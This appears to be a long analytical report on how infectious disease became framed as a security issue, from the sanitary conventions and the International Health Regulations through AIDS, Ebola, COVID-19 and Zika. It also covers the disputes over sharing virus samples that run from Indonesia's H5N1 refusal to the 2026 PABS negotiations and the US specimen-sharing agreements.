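The American State Department complained in 1947 that many countries were bound only by obsolete health treaties or by none. WHO, founded the next year, replaced the treaties in 1951 with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 it revised these and renamed them the International Health Regulations. By the early 1980s, after the eradication of smallpox, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. The rules did not extend beyond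 named diseases until they were revised in 2005.

The 1969 regulations required countries to report cases of the listed diseases, and in return limited what other countries could do to their ships, goods and travellers. *International Health regulations*, from Malta's Environmental Health Directorate, gives their purpose as "maximum security" against the spread of disease with "minimum interference with world traffic". The Italian delegate, Count d'Arco, used similar language in Venice in 1892, when he asked for a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce".

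### How much does the colonial origin explain?

In the broadest version of the colonial-origins argument, White's *Epidemic Orientalism* (2023) holds that the regulations have kept the same mission since their founding and have served to protect the global north. The *Review of Epidemic Orientalism* summarises the idea behind them as a division of "the West from the rest", in which the south is seen as the source of illness and a danger to the civilised world. *Epidemic Orientalism* also describes the conventions' effects in the colonies, where governments afraid of losing their trade with Europe built monitoring systems and new, repressive ways of controlling the population.

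King (2002), in *Security, Disease, Commerce*, argues that public health in Western Europe and the United States has been mainly a state activity for five centuries, and has always had close ties to security and trade. Colonial doctors first looked after European soldiers, traders and settlers, and later treated local people mainly to secure a supply of healthy workers. If King is right, public health was never purely humanitarian, though critics of securitization sometimes write as though it was until the health security of recent decades corrupted it.

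Britain, which had the largest empire, resisted quarantine for forty years, and France and Germany, which agreed on little else, combined against it. These quarrels count against the idea of a common imperial plan. But British resistance did little for Indians or pilgrims. It kept serious controls out of India, which is partly why the quarantine stations ended up on the Red Sea. The quarrels also support the view that trade greatly influenced where the burden fell.

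Huber, who is critical of the conferences, writes that the Ottoman government also became a "critical driver" in carrying out the international measures and in defending its own territory against cholera from India. Cholera could kill people in Izmir as well as in Marseille, so a station on the Red Sea protected both cities, however unfair the division of seats and costs.

The rules reflected science as well as governments' interests. *1851 International Sanitary Conference and the construction of an international sphere*, an Edinburgh thesis, concludes that international health governance came out of struggles and compromises among experts as well as diplomats. The Dresden rules were gentler than the old quarantines partly because doctors understood cholera better by 1893. Interests seem to have affected how soon each government accepted a scientific finding, as British conduct in Rome suggests,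 but governments did eventually accept the findings.

It is also unclear how much the treaties protected anyone's health. In 1894, Koch dismissed the cholera treaties as superfluous because he thought each country should "seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out". Fidler agrees that in many Western countries domestic sanitary reform did more than treaties to reduce deaths from infectious disease in the early twentieth century. If so, the conventions may have mainly benefited shipowners and their better-off passengers. The poor of Europe's port cities, whom cholera hit hardest, benefited more from domestic reform.

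For the period before 1938, the colonial reading is largely right about who bore the burden, but weaker where it implies that Europeans agreed on a design. Extending it to 1969 takes further evidence, and the list of diseases is not enough to support that. *An Awkward Fit*, an article on drug-resistant infections, observes that the early conventions were meant to contain well-defined pathogens, mostly on their way from Asia to Europe and North America. The 1951 list left out malaria and tuberculosis, which killed far more people in poor countries. But a list made for border control will naturally favour diseases that border control might stop, and inspecting ships does little about malaria in a country that already has it.

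The interests of poor countries can also explain why the wording of 1969 resembles that of 1892. A poor country that reports cholera can lose its food exports and its tourists within days, so it has much to gain from limits on how its neighbours may respond. In 1892 the demand for minimum interference mainly served European shipping. By 1969 many former colonies were voting members of WHO, and some had their own reasons to want similar wording.

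WHO had more than one origin. *International health work the beginnings* (2011) traces the sanitary conferences to the conflict between trade and disease control, but it also notes that WHO's constitution aims for the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and that the League's Health Organisation inspired the constitution's drafters. A history of WHO could as easily begin there and reach a much more flattering conclusion. King finds colonial and later ideas about health deeply entangled, but also sees real differences, such as a shift from guarding territory to managing networks of information and trade.

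The origin of these rules is still useful evidence about health framings because it shows that a system can be described in medical language, based on sound science and have its rules negotiated openly, even as it burdens some people for the safety and convenience of others. It cannot show that a later rule does the same. That requires examining the later rule as Huber examined al-Tur, to find out who pays for the controls, who runs them and whose ships pass without stopping.

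## How did infectious disease become a matter of national security?

For most of the Cold War, governments left foreign epidemics to port authorities and health ministries. According to Think Global Health, an online magazine on health policy, American officials rarely, if ever, called foreign epidemics a threat to national security while they had the Soviet Union to worry about. Health cooperation was "low politics", like humanitarian aid and human rights. The Soviet collapse made room on the security agenda for dangers that cross borders, including terrorism and pandemics.

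By then, AIDS had shown that a previously unknown disease could kill on a huge scale. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *Emerging Infections: Microbial Threats to Health in the United States*, which Wenham cites in describing how the link between health and security became entrenched. The 1969 regulations applied to a list of diseases, which couldn't include a virus that nobody had identified. Anyone who took emerging infections seriously would therefore want constant, worldwide surveillance.

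Fear of deliberate outbreaks grew in the 1990s. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread infectious agents in and around Tokyo before attacking the city's subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. In 1996 Congress passed a law to prepare American states for chemical, biological and radiological terrorism, and President Clinton issued a directive on infectious diseases. Doctors and security officials had a reason to work together, because in the first days of an outbreak nobody may know whether it is natural. When West Nile virus appeared in New York in 1999, some people suspected an attack, though no evidence supported the suspicion.

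### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000, the National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* set out the American intelligence agencies' case that infectious disease threatened national security. Infectious diseases were killing about 170,000 Americans a year, nearly twice as many as in 1980, but the analysts called the danger at home "relatively modest" compared with that from other illnesses. They worried more about other countries. In some, HIV infected between 10 and 60 per cent of soldiers and potential recruits, and disease could cost some African economies a fifth or more of their GDP by 2010. The analysts expected people to fight harder over the resources that were left, and called the link between disease and political instability "indirect but real". Their evidence was a study that found a strong correlation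 between infant mortality and instability, which is fairly thin support because poverty or bad government could cause both.

In 2000, while the United States held the presidency of the UN Security Council, Vice President Al Gore opened a Council session on AIDS in Africa. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Vice President Al Gore* (2000), he noted that the Council had never discussed a health issue as a security threat in more than 4,000 meetings. He predicted that AIDS would kill about as many people in the first decade of the new century as all the wars of the previous century had. More than forty speakers addressed the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS On Peace and Security* (2000), and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said that AIDS was doing at least as much damage in Africa as war. Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reported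 that Gore had pledged an extra $100 million, when experts thought the crisis could cost $2.3 billion.

In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, its first on a health issue. The Council stated cautiously that HIV/AIDS "may pose a risk to stability and security" if governments did not bring it under control. It also asked for more training of peacekeepers in HIV prevention and encouraged governments to offer their troops voluntary, confidential testing and treatment.

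The United Nations (2000) record of the meeting shows that some delegates wanted more than this. Malaysia's delegate asked for strict, regular medical checks and said the virus was as deadly as the enemies peacekeepers usually met. Namibia's delegate said prevention was not enough and asked for affordable drugs, appealing to what scholars call humanitarian biomedicine, which treats sick people on the basis of need. The British delegate said HIV/AIDS was more than a public health issue, but that the Security Council was not primarily responsible for tackling it. In securitization theory's terms, the world's most powerful state made a securitizing move before an audience with authority. The audience largely agreed, but hardly any exceptional measures followed.

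Larger sums came in 2003, when George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which allocated $15 billion in its first five years, according to *U.S. Foreign Aid and the African AIDS Epidemic*. Both security and humanitarian arguments helped win the money.

### Did AIDS bring down states?

The predicted wave of state collapses did not happen. *HIV/aids and security* (McInnes, 2006) examined the Security Council's claims that HIV endangered internal stability, national security and peacekeepers, and found the causal links weaker than the Council had suggested. Two years later, *HIV/AIDS, conflict and security in Africa* reported little evidence that HIV threatened the security of states in the traditional sense, although it was shortening lives, weakening workforces and diverting money from development. Wenham cites 2007 research by Pieter Fourie that also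 did not find the feared breakdown of society.

Gore's comparison with war was also very inaccurate. The intelligence analysts estimated that AIDS killed about 2.3 million people in 1998. At that rate, it would kill 23 million over a decade, and the Second World War alone killed at least twice that many. AIDS deaths had been rising fast, but they would have had to multiply several times over for the prediction to come true.

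The alarm may still have been justified, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look mistaken afterwards, and HIV drugs reached millions of Africans in the years that followed, partly with PEPFAR's money. But when McInnes wrote, treatment had only begun to reach most of the continent, so the link between AIDS and failing states was probably weak from the start.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) argues that describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat had both benefits and drawbacks for people with the disease. It could bring attention and money, but it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties. A government that helps because it feels threatened may give only as much as its own interests require, and may treat its soldiers and elites first. Calling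 HIV an overwhelming threat also works against campaigners who want people to see it as a normal illness.

The events of 2000 support some of this. Resolution 1308 was mainly about troops, as Elbe would expect, but it kept testing voluntary. Peter Piot, head of the UN's AIDS programme, told the meeting that tests needed informed consent and counselling. Elbe concludes that securitization theory cannot resolve the dilemma, though people who know the dangers can try to reduce them.

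According to *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, non-communicable diseases with comparable death tolls did not count as security threats because security analysts did not think they significantly affected the strategic interests of powerful states.

### WHO adopts the phrase and drops it

Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Global Health Security and Its Discontents*, finds that some WHO staff firmly resisted treating health as security, and that WHO adopted the phrase "global health security" only in 2001. It used the phrase in a report that asked its member states to endorse a network of outbreak specialists and finish revising the International Health Regulations. In 2007, WHO devoted its annual World Health Report to the idea.

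Several governments objected. In 2008 Brazil's delegate complained that the 2007 report contained "confrontational language" better suited to the Security Council. Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand had already rejected a European attempt to put "global health security" into a draft agreement on sharing influenza viruses. WHO's laboratories had passed Indonesia's virus samples on for vaccine production, and Indonesia had stopped sending them after learning that it would still have to queue for the drugs it wanted to buy.

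By 2014 WHO had almost entirely stopped using the phrase "health security" and described the same work, including the IHR, in technical terms. The programmes mostly carried on, which suggests that a change of vocabulary may not change policy. Governments were also inconsistent about the phrase. Thailand opposed it in 2007 but used it in 2013 to ask for more influenza vaccine. Holst and van de Pas (2023) report in *The biomedical securitization of global health* that WHO's member states have never agreed on a resolution defining health security.

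### Ebola and COVID-19

While WHO was backing away from the phrase, the United States was promoting it. In February 2014 the US government launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments to improve how countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. That summer the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone got out of control, and at the end of August the three countries' presidents wrote to the UN asking for a coordinated international response. By mid-September cases were doubling every three weeks.

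On 18 September 2014, the Security Council adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" (United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). Under the UN Charter, such a finding allows the Council to order sanctions or the use of force. The Council ordered neither, but asked governments to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff, and to lift the travel and border restrictions that were isolating the three countries. It used a security claim to argue for opening borders, unlike the minister in the Tarn fever example, who used one to seal a border.

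According to the Global Observatory, a record 134 countries co-sponsored the UN Security Council's 2014 resolution on Ebola, which was the first to declare a health issue a threat to international peace and security. The UN also set up its first mission to fight a disease.

The Council did much less about COVID-19. It did not adopt resolution 2532 until 1 July 2020, partly because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention WHO. The resolution described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, weaker wording than the Council had used for Ebola. The Council demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a pause of at least ninety days to let aid through, but said little about controlling the disease. Emergency measures came from national governments. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd treats some of their responses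 as full securitization and not just rhetoric. The strength of the Council's language has therefore been a poor guide to how many people a disease endangers or how drastically governments respond.

### Soldiers, and attacks on health workers

In 2019 Wenham argued that three changes could undermine health security: people were applying the label to too many issues, armed forces had become directly involved in fighting outbreaks, and health workers had become targets.

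Wenham quotes a joke by Gavin Yamey, a global health researcher, that toenail fungus would be the next health security threat. But Wenham also considers the reply that health security was always a broad idea. WHO's 2007 report had already listed economic instability, humanitarian emergencies and environmental change among the risks to it. If so, academics may have been wrong to think the term ever meant only fast-moving infections.

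Soldiers from several countries, including China, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, went to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic. They built treatment centres, trained health workers, treated some patients and helped organise quarantine and contact tracing. According to Wenham, they were deployed partly because charities could not find enough volunteers willing to risk infection. Holst and van de Pas note that Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that normally keeps well away from armies, asked for soldiers. Wenham also suspects that some armies were looking for work in a fairly peaceful period, and mentions talk of a link between the British deployment and a coming review of military spending. Wenham presents this as anecdote, and it doesn't deserve much weight.

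Brazil's response to Zika is better evidence that armies were becoming a normal part of disease control, because the government turned to its armed forces first. It used 60 per cent of them to fumigate, attack mosquito breeding grounds and teach people about the disease. International guidelines say that foreign armies should help in disasters only when there is no comparable civilian alternative, but these did not restrict Brazil's use of its own troops. Several countries, including Bangladesh, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Vietnam, have also given their armed forces a role in their plans under the Global Health Security Agenda.

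Health workers have come under attack in several outbreaks:

- In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake vaccination drive in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. Attacks on polio vaccinators followed, and the soldiers who escorted them became targets too.
- In Guinea, people killed members of an Ebola team and drove others into hiding in the bush.
- In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an Ebola outbreak began in 2018, attackers set fire to treatment centres and killed a senior WHO official. Each attack interrupted the tracing of contacts and gave the virus more time to spread.

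Wenham says only that the attacks are "perhaps" a consequence of securitization, and the caution is justified. In Guinea, people distrusted the government and feared that foreign companies would take their land, and the first Ebola teams had made little effort to talk to them. Eastern Congo was at war before Ebola arrived. Soldiers and police escorted health workers there partly because the work was already dangerous, although Médecins Sans Frontières condemned the "militarised" response. Health workers are also attacked in Syria and Yemen, for reasons that have little to do with outbreak control. The Pakistani case is the clearest, but the trouble there came from the CIA pretending to do public health work. That is a good reason to keep intelligence work and public health separate, but using the language of health would not have prevented the trouble, since the CIA was relying on people's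 trust in medicine.

### The case for health security

Wenham wants to keep health security but proposes a scale of terms, with "global health emergency" for the gravest outbreaks and milder words such as "threat" and "concern" below it, so that a strong warning keeps its force. Soldiers might then help in an emergency but stay out of routine preparation.

The financial argument is the easiest to document. The United States approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola in West Africa and $1.1 billion for Zika. Kamradt-Scott reports that WHO's two-year budget grew from $1.6 billion in 1998–99 to $4.2 billion in 2008–09, and that official aid and private funding for health more than tripled between 1998 and 2012, to $28.2 billion. Kamradt-Scott acknowledges that much of this growth was due to the UN's development goals and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria rather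 than fear of epidemics. The extra money also gave donors more control, since by 2010–11 they had reserved about 91 per cent of their voluntary contributions to WHO for purposes they chose.

Security language also got health experts into meetings they had not attended before. One official told researchers studying British policy that academics now sat on cabinet committees "with four-star generals" and could ask for research funding because they were talking about things that might kill millions. Kamradt-Scott wonders whether this made some of them slow to criticise treating disease as a security issue.

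When Zika became a security matter, several Latin American governments quickly reduced mosquito numbers, which cut infections with Zika, dengue, chikungunya and yellow fever. The last three arguably cause more illness and death than Zika but had never attracted such an effort. The gain may not last, because spraying does not address the poor housing and uncollected waste in which mosquitoes breed.

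Under the 2005 IHR, countries accepted duties to detect and report dangerous outbreaks of any kind. Wenham calls the system around these rules one of the best examples of international cooperation on any subject, and makes the defenders' most ambitious claim, that it would arguably not exist if governments had not come to see disease as a security problem. That is plausible but hard to prove. The revision was already under way when WHO adopted security language in 2001, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 gave governments a strong reason to finish it whether or not they called disease a security problem.

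### When is securitization justified?

Most critics of securitization prefer ordinary politics and most defenders point to results, which leaves open how to judge a particular case. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, adapts the traditional rules for a just war. An actor may begin to securitize an issue only if it meets five conditions:

- There is a real threat, sufficiently probable, to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
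- The referent object deserves protection. People always do, but a state does only if it meets its members' basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- The actor sincerely intends to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

The measures should address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Officials must end them once the threat is over, ideally with a public announcement, and should take steps to prevent a relapse. Floyd thinks securitization becomes a duty if all these conditions permit it and ordinary politics has already failed. *When is securitization morally required* develops this argument further.

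Ebola in 2014 probably meets the five conditions. The danger to people in three countries was grave and immediate, civilian efforts had failed, and the affected governments had asked for help. Sincerity is the doubtful condition, since some of the countries that sent help were also protecting themselves. Zika is a harder case because, although it seriously harmed newborns, Brazil turned to its army before showing that civilian health workers could not do the job. The claim that HIV endangered states was too weakly supported to meet the first condition, although the danger to millions of people was real. On Floyd's account, that danger would have justified exceptional measures to protect patients, but not measures to protect states from patients.

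Critics doubt that officials could use such a test. Ian Loader, a criminologist writing in the same symposium, says that officials often deny securitizing anything, sometimes while doing it, and so may reject the test altogether. Floyd's test is also so strict that there may be no real case that passes it. The *Summer 2020 (34.2) Review* (2020) adds that the idea of an "objective existential threat" is likely to trouble some scholars in the field, because the theory was meant to study how people come to regard something as a threat. Floyd answers that only a real threat can justify breaking the rules. This seems right for anyone who has to decide what to do in an epidemic.

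### Has national security been stretched too far?

In 2024 the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American officials had called so many things national security priorities since the Cold War that the concept was "increasingly meaningless". His examples included HIV/AIDS, pandemics and climate change. He proposed sorting threats by urgency and ranking them every year.

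Think Global Health applies the argument to health and concludes, more harshly, that securitization has failed by its own standards. Both American parties had called pandemics a national security priority for decades, yet the country was badly prepared for COVID-19. Wenham had written in 2019, a few months before the pandemic began, that health security had proved it could reduce the spread of dangerous pathogens.

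PEPFAR is a particularly difficult case for defenders of the security argument. AIDS in Africa posed at most an indirect threat to the United States, yet it got a large and lasting programme, while preparation for a pandemic that would threaten Americans directly got much less. If governments spent because of the security argument, one would expect pandemic preparation to have received more. PEPFAR may have lasted because it had patients to treat and a humanitarian cause that politicians could support year after year, whereas money for outbreaks tends to arrive during an emergency.

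American politicians no longer agree that pandemics are a security threat. Think Global Health reports that COVID-19 divided the parties so badly that the country is less prepared for a serious outbreak than it was before, and describes the result as much as desecuritization as securitization. Floyd found a similar pattern for the environment under George W. Bush, when the security language disappeared and ordinary policy did not replace it.

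## Who benefits when global health is organised around security?

PEPFAR treats people who already have HIV, while the Global Health Security Agenda prepares for outbreaks that may never happen. In 2010 the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff argued that projects like these belong to two different regimes, humanitarian biomedicine and global health security. He argued that people conflate the two because "global health" sounds virtuous and apolitical, which helps it win support from health agencies, religious groups and philanthropists. Using the same label for both makes it harder to see who gets the help.

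### Lakoff's two regimes

In *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, a follow-up essay in the journal *Humanity*, Lakoff distinguishes health security from humanitarian biomedicine by which diseases they target, whom they protect and how. Health security targets outbreaks that have not happened yet but could be catastrophic for systems a society depends on. It protects populations by watching for new diseases and keeping drugs, vaccine contracts and spare hospital capacity ready. Humanitarian biomedicine targets diseases that people already have, mostly in places with poor health services, and treats patients directly, whatever their nationality.

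Lakoff criticises health security for combining global alert systems with response systems that remain national. A laboratory in a poor country may detect a new virus and warn the world, but rich countries hold most of the stockpiles and vaccine contracts that governments then draw on.

Many of the diseases that humanitarian programmes treat are chronic, but the programmes' donors respond to acute emergencies and may lose interest when the next one happens elsewhere. Health security programmes risk losing credibility when they prepare for a disaster that does not come. Swine flu in 2009 turned out to be less deadly than seasonal flu, and critics accused WHO of helping drug companies to exaggerate the threat. Lakoff thinks this criticism overlooks the preparations governments had already made for a deadlier bird flu. They had built up stockpiles, plans and emergency centres, and once WHO declared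 a pandemic, officials could hardly leave them unused. If swine flu had been as deadly as people first feared, the stockpiles would not have reached most of the world, and humanitarian organisations could not have treated everyone who was left out.

### Does the distinction hold up?

Kennedy (2023), in *Global health governance responds to COVID-19*, tested the distinction on 486 public documents from the first 26 months of the pandemic, including 238 from WHO, 130 from Médecins Sans Frontières and 118 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Kennedy used 122 codes, 60 for health security (such as "threat" and "surveillance") and 62 for humanitarian biomedicine (such as "equity" and "access"). Two assistants checked how the documents used these terms in context.

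The CDC and Médecins Sans Frontières largely fitted Lakoff's account. Eighteen of the CDC's twenty most frequent codes were security codes, while seven of the charity's top ten were humanitarian. WHO used both, stressing surveillance and containment for the first two months and then mostly equity and access. It used the phrase "global health security" only eight times. Kennedy also looked at whom each organisation spoke of protecting. The CDC referred to America or Americans in 52 per cent of cases. WHO most often referred to vulnerable groups, at 28 per cent, and referred to the whole world in 21 per cent.

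The CDC result is less striking than it looks because the security codes included "America", and a national health agency will name its own country often, whatever its motives. They also included "protect", the charity's most frequent code, which usually referred to vulnerable people. The change at WHO is more informative, but it was a change in language. COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme WHO sponsored, still struggled to get doses while rich countries bought boosters for their own citizens.

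Individual professionals are harder to sort than organisations. Butcher, Kingori and Parker (2026), in *Four moral models of global health security*, interviewed 38 people who worked in or near the field and found four ways of thinking about it, which the same person often combined:

- The threat model is about preventing large outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.
- The collective model extends security to any health problem that needs action across borders. One interviewee included tobacco.
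- The reframing model uses the money and attention that security attracts to meet other needs. An interviewee whose brief was an Ebola laboratory in Sierra Leone thought it should also test for hepatitis, which local people needed more urgently.
- The humanitarian model is about relieving present suffering, whatever the cause, and has little use for the idea of health security.

The Sierra Leone laboratory suggests that the two regimes can share equipment and staff, which makes them less separate in practice than in Lakoff's scheme. Some interviewees from poorer countries also held the threat model to some extent because they were concerned about large outbreaks, so it is not purely a rich-country view. How common it is in poorer countries is hard to judge from these interviews, since 28 of the 38 interviewees worked in high-income ones.

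Butcher and colleagues doubt that adding the diseases of poor countries to health security would be enough to make it fairer. If governments treated malaria as a security problem, they might concentrate on stopping mosquitoes from spreading to new places instead of giving bed nets to people who already live with the disease.

### Indonesia stops sending its viruses

In December 2006, Indonesia began refusing to send samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO, which turned the gap between global alerts and national responses into an open dispute. Many experts expected H5N1 to cause the next pandemic, and no country had been hit harder by it. For about fifty years, WHO's partner laboratories had analysed new influenza viruses, mostly from Asia, and manufacturers had used the results to update their vaccines.

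Indonesia was reportedly reacting to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008). WHO then acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries supplied samples for free and that companies turned them into products those countries could not afford.

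The Indonesian health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, defended the refusal with the idea of "viral sovereignty", which holds that a country has rights over the viruses found on its territory. In *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, published by Project Syndicate, the diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett called this idea "dangerous and morally reprehensible", since viruses cross borders and threaten everyone. They had a point about the danger, because if the virus had started to spread easily between people, missing samples could have delayed a vaccine for Indonesians as well as foreigners. But their argument gives no reason why Indonesia should have kept supplying samples to a system that offered it no vaccine.

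Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* holds securitization partly responsible for the dispute over sharing virus samples. As fear of a pandemic spread, many governments rushed to stockpile scarce antiviral drugs and vaccines. Developing countries saw that they would probably miss out, and some began to question what they gained from sharing. This is plausible, but the shortage and the patents would have existed without any security language. The alarm probably sped up the competition for supplies and made it more visible.

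Indonesia got some of what it wanted. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* recounts that eighteen Asia-Pacific countries backed Indonesia's call for fairer access to vaccines in March 2007, and that in May the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, told WHO to set up an international vaccine stockpile. Indonesia resumed some virus sharing that September. The larger dispute lasted until 2011, when WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

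The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and it shares benefits in two main ways. Manufacturers help fund the laboratory network that tracks these viruses, and legal guarantees direct some vaccines and other products to affected and vulnerable populations according to public health need. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, works with national influenza centres under the framework to strengthen surveillance. The guarantees are largely untested because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, and they did not cover COVID-19 because it is caused by a coronavirus.

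Refusing to share samples was risky, but the framework would probably not exist if Indonesia had kept sending them and only complained. If countries are asked to report dangerous AI capabilities to an international network, as the World Internet Conference group proposed, they will probably ask what they will get in return.

### The missing part of the Pandemic Agreement

The unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines made many governments want firm guarantees for other diseases too. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but they postponed its most disputed part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under PABS, countries would share pathogens and genetic data and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. The Agreement requires sharing in both directions "on an equal footing".

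Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they settle its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and at least sixty must then join before it takes effect (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and were given until May 2027. They reaffirmed the new target in November 2026 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

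The African countries have proposed a "federated model", which Cullinan (2026) describes in *Pandemic Talks*. A country that found a dangerous virus would keep the samples and data in its own facility or a regional one. A manufacturer that wanted access would register in a central catalogue, accept the facility's terms and sign a contract with WHO. It could then analyse the data where they are held and take away only the results. In return, it would have to donate 10 per cent of any resulting products and sell another 10 per cent at cost. If it made 50 million doses of a vaccine, for example, it would donate 5 million and sell another 5 million at cost. WHO would coordinate the distribution according to need.

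The European Union and others object that this could slow access in an emergency. The African countries reply in their proposal that a similar European network, covering 22 countries, answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. This shows that the technology works, but not that every country has the laboratories and computers to run it. The African countries are themselves asking for money and technical help with this.

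Indonesia now speaks for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China and India. It wants the terms of benefit-sharing to be settled in advance and to be as clear as the terms of access. At the November talks, Indonesia said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

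The European Union prefers a "hybrid model" based on current practice, in which scientists post genetic sequences on several platforms with different rules. Its proposal, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), would let each country choose among three ways of giving access, so that none has to share openly. According to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), industrialised countries resist blanket contracts because applying the full terms to everyone from the earliest stage of research could delay the work, burden small companies and encourage scientists to bypass the system. Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that the hybrid would let people use some databases anonymously, without promising anything in return.

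The two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. Buder points out that both models include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and permanent identifiers that trace a sequence back to its source. One remaining dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use in separate negotiations with each manufacturer. This matters a great deal to poor countries, because with only minimum terms they would have to approve the annex before knowing what WHO could get from the companies.

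Another dispute is about timing. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a Third World Network account, reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not commit to sharing vaccines and drugs at that stage. One developing-country delegate said that in that case his side could not accept a duty to share pathogens either. The European Union has shifted somewhat, accepting that some benefits should be shared in emergencies short of a pandemic. Many countries also want a new pathogen reported to WHO within 24 hours of identification, while others want to assess the risk first.

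### Can poor countries use viruses as leverage?

Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, thinks tying vaccines to samples is a mistake. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and that restricting access hinders research everyone needs. Love would instead have governments approve a product for sale only if the company has signed an agreement with WHO on access for other countries.

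The Zika epidemic supports the first part of this argument. In 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up foreign access to samples of the virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that negotiations over access became redundant when the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where American researchers could easily collect their own samples. Brazil's control over the virus had delayed research and gained the country little in return.

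Pakistan, speaking for a group of WHO members, replied in November 2026 that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as lawful, timely and traceable access to it. This is a fair objection when a company needs a steady supply of well-documented samples, but it is weak when the company needs only a single sequence. Love's alternative is also difficult because the most effective pressure would have to come from the governments with the largest drug markets. The United States has left WHO and takes no part in the talks, and a government that wants its own citizens served first may not want to delay a vaccine on behalf of foreigners.

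### The American agreements

Under a strategy released in September 2025, the United States is instead offering countries five-year health agreements in which American aid falls as the partner's own spending rises, as KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) explains. It has also asked partners to sign a separate agreement on sharing specimens. At least eleven countries, all African, had signed one by July 2026, according to *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) by Public Citizen, an American consumer group.

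Early drafts of the specimen-sharing agreements caused alarm because they required countries to send specimens within five days of detection and to keep doing so for 25 years, although the aid would last only five. At least one of the signed texts is milder. Mozambique's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (U.S. Department of State, 2025) lasts five years and gives the country eight working days after an American request. A national authority can review each transfer but cannot unreasonably withhold approval.

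The benefits Mozambique gets in return are much less certain than its own contribution. If someone develops a vaccine or drug "primarily" from its specimens, the United States will place Mozambique's request "immediately behind" American domestic need, provided funds are available. The United States will also make "best efforts" to supply the product at no more than the price it pays itself. Public Citizen notes that many vaccines combine material from several sources, which would let the United States argue that no one country's specimens were primary. The American companies and laboratories that receive the specimens make no binding promise to share anything.

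The agreement, whose stated purpose is "to promote global health security", closely matches Lakoff's description. The partner country has to send specimens within days but receives medicine only after Americans have enough. Being next in line after the United States could still be better than what many African countries had during COVID-19, and a government might reasonably prefer it to a PABS system that does not exist yet.

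The agreement does not stop Mozambique from joining PABS, but Mozambique affirms that no multilateral arrangement will "prejudice its compliance". A virus could therefore reach an American company without the company signing any contract with WHO. Public Citizen suggests that African governments always share through common databases instead of directly with the United States. The Mozambican text allows this for genetic sequences, but only through a public database, and using one would give up the national control that the federated model is meant to preserve.

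The wider health agreements also pay for medicines and health workers, so a country that refuses to share specimens from a future outbreak may lose treatment for people who are ill now. Under Mozambique's agreement, failure to comply could change planned American aid. Zimbabwe turned down its deal in February 2026, partly over specimens and data, and in September the United States ended all health assistance to the country. But refusal does not always lead to a loss of aid. Kenya and Tanzania say they signed no specimen-sharing agreement. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reports that Zambia got the specimen clauses removed, and its health minister still expected $1.5 billion from the United States over five years.

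## Do the International Health Regulations keep emergency measures in check?

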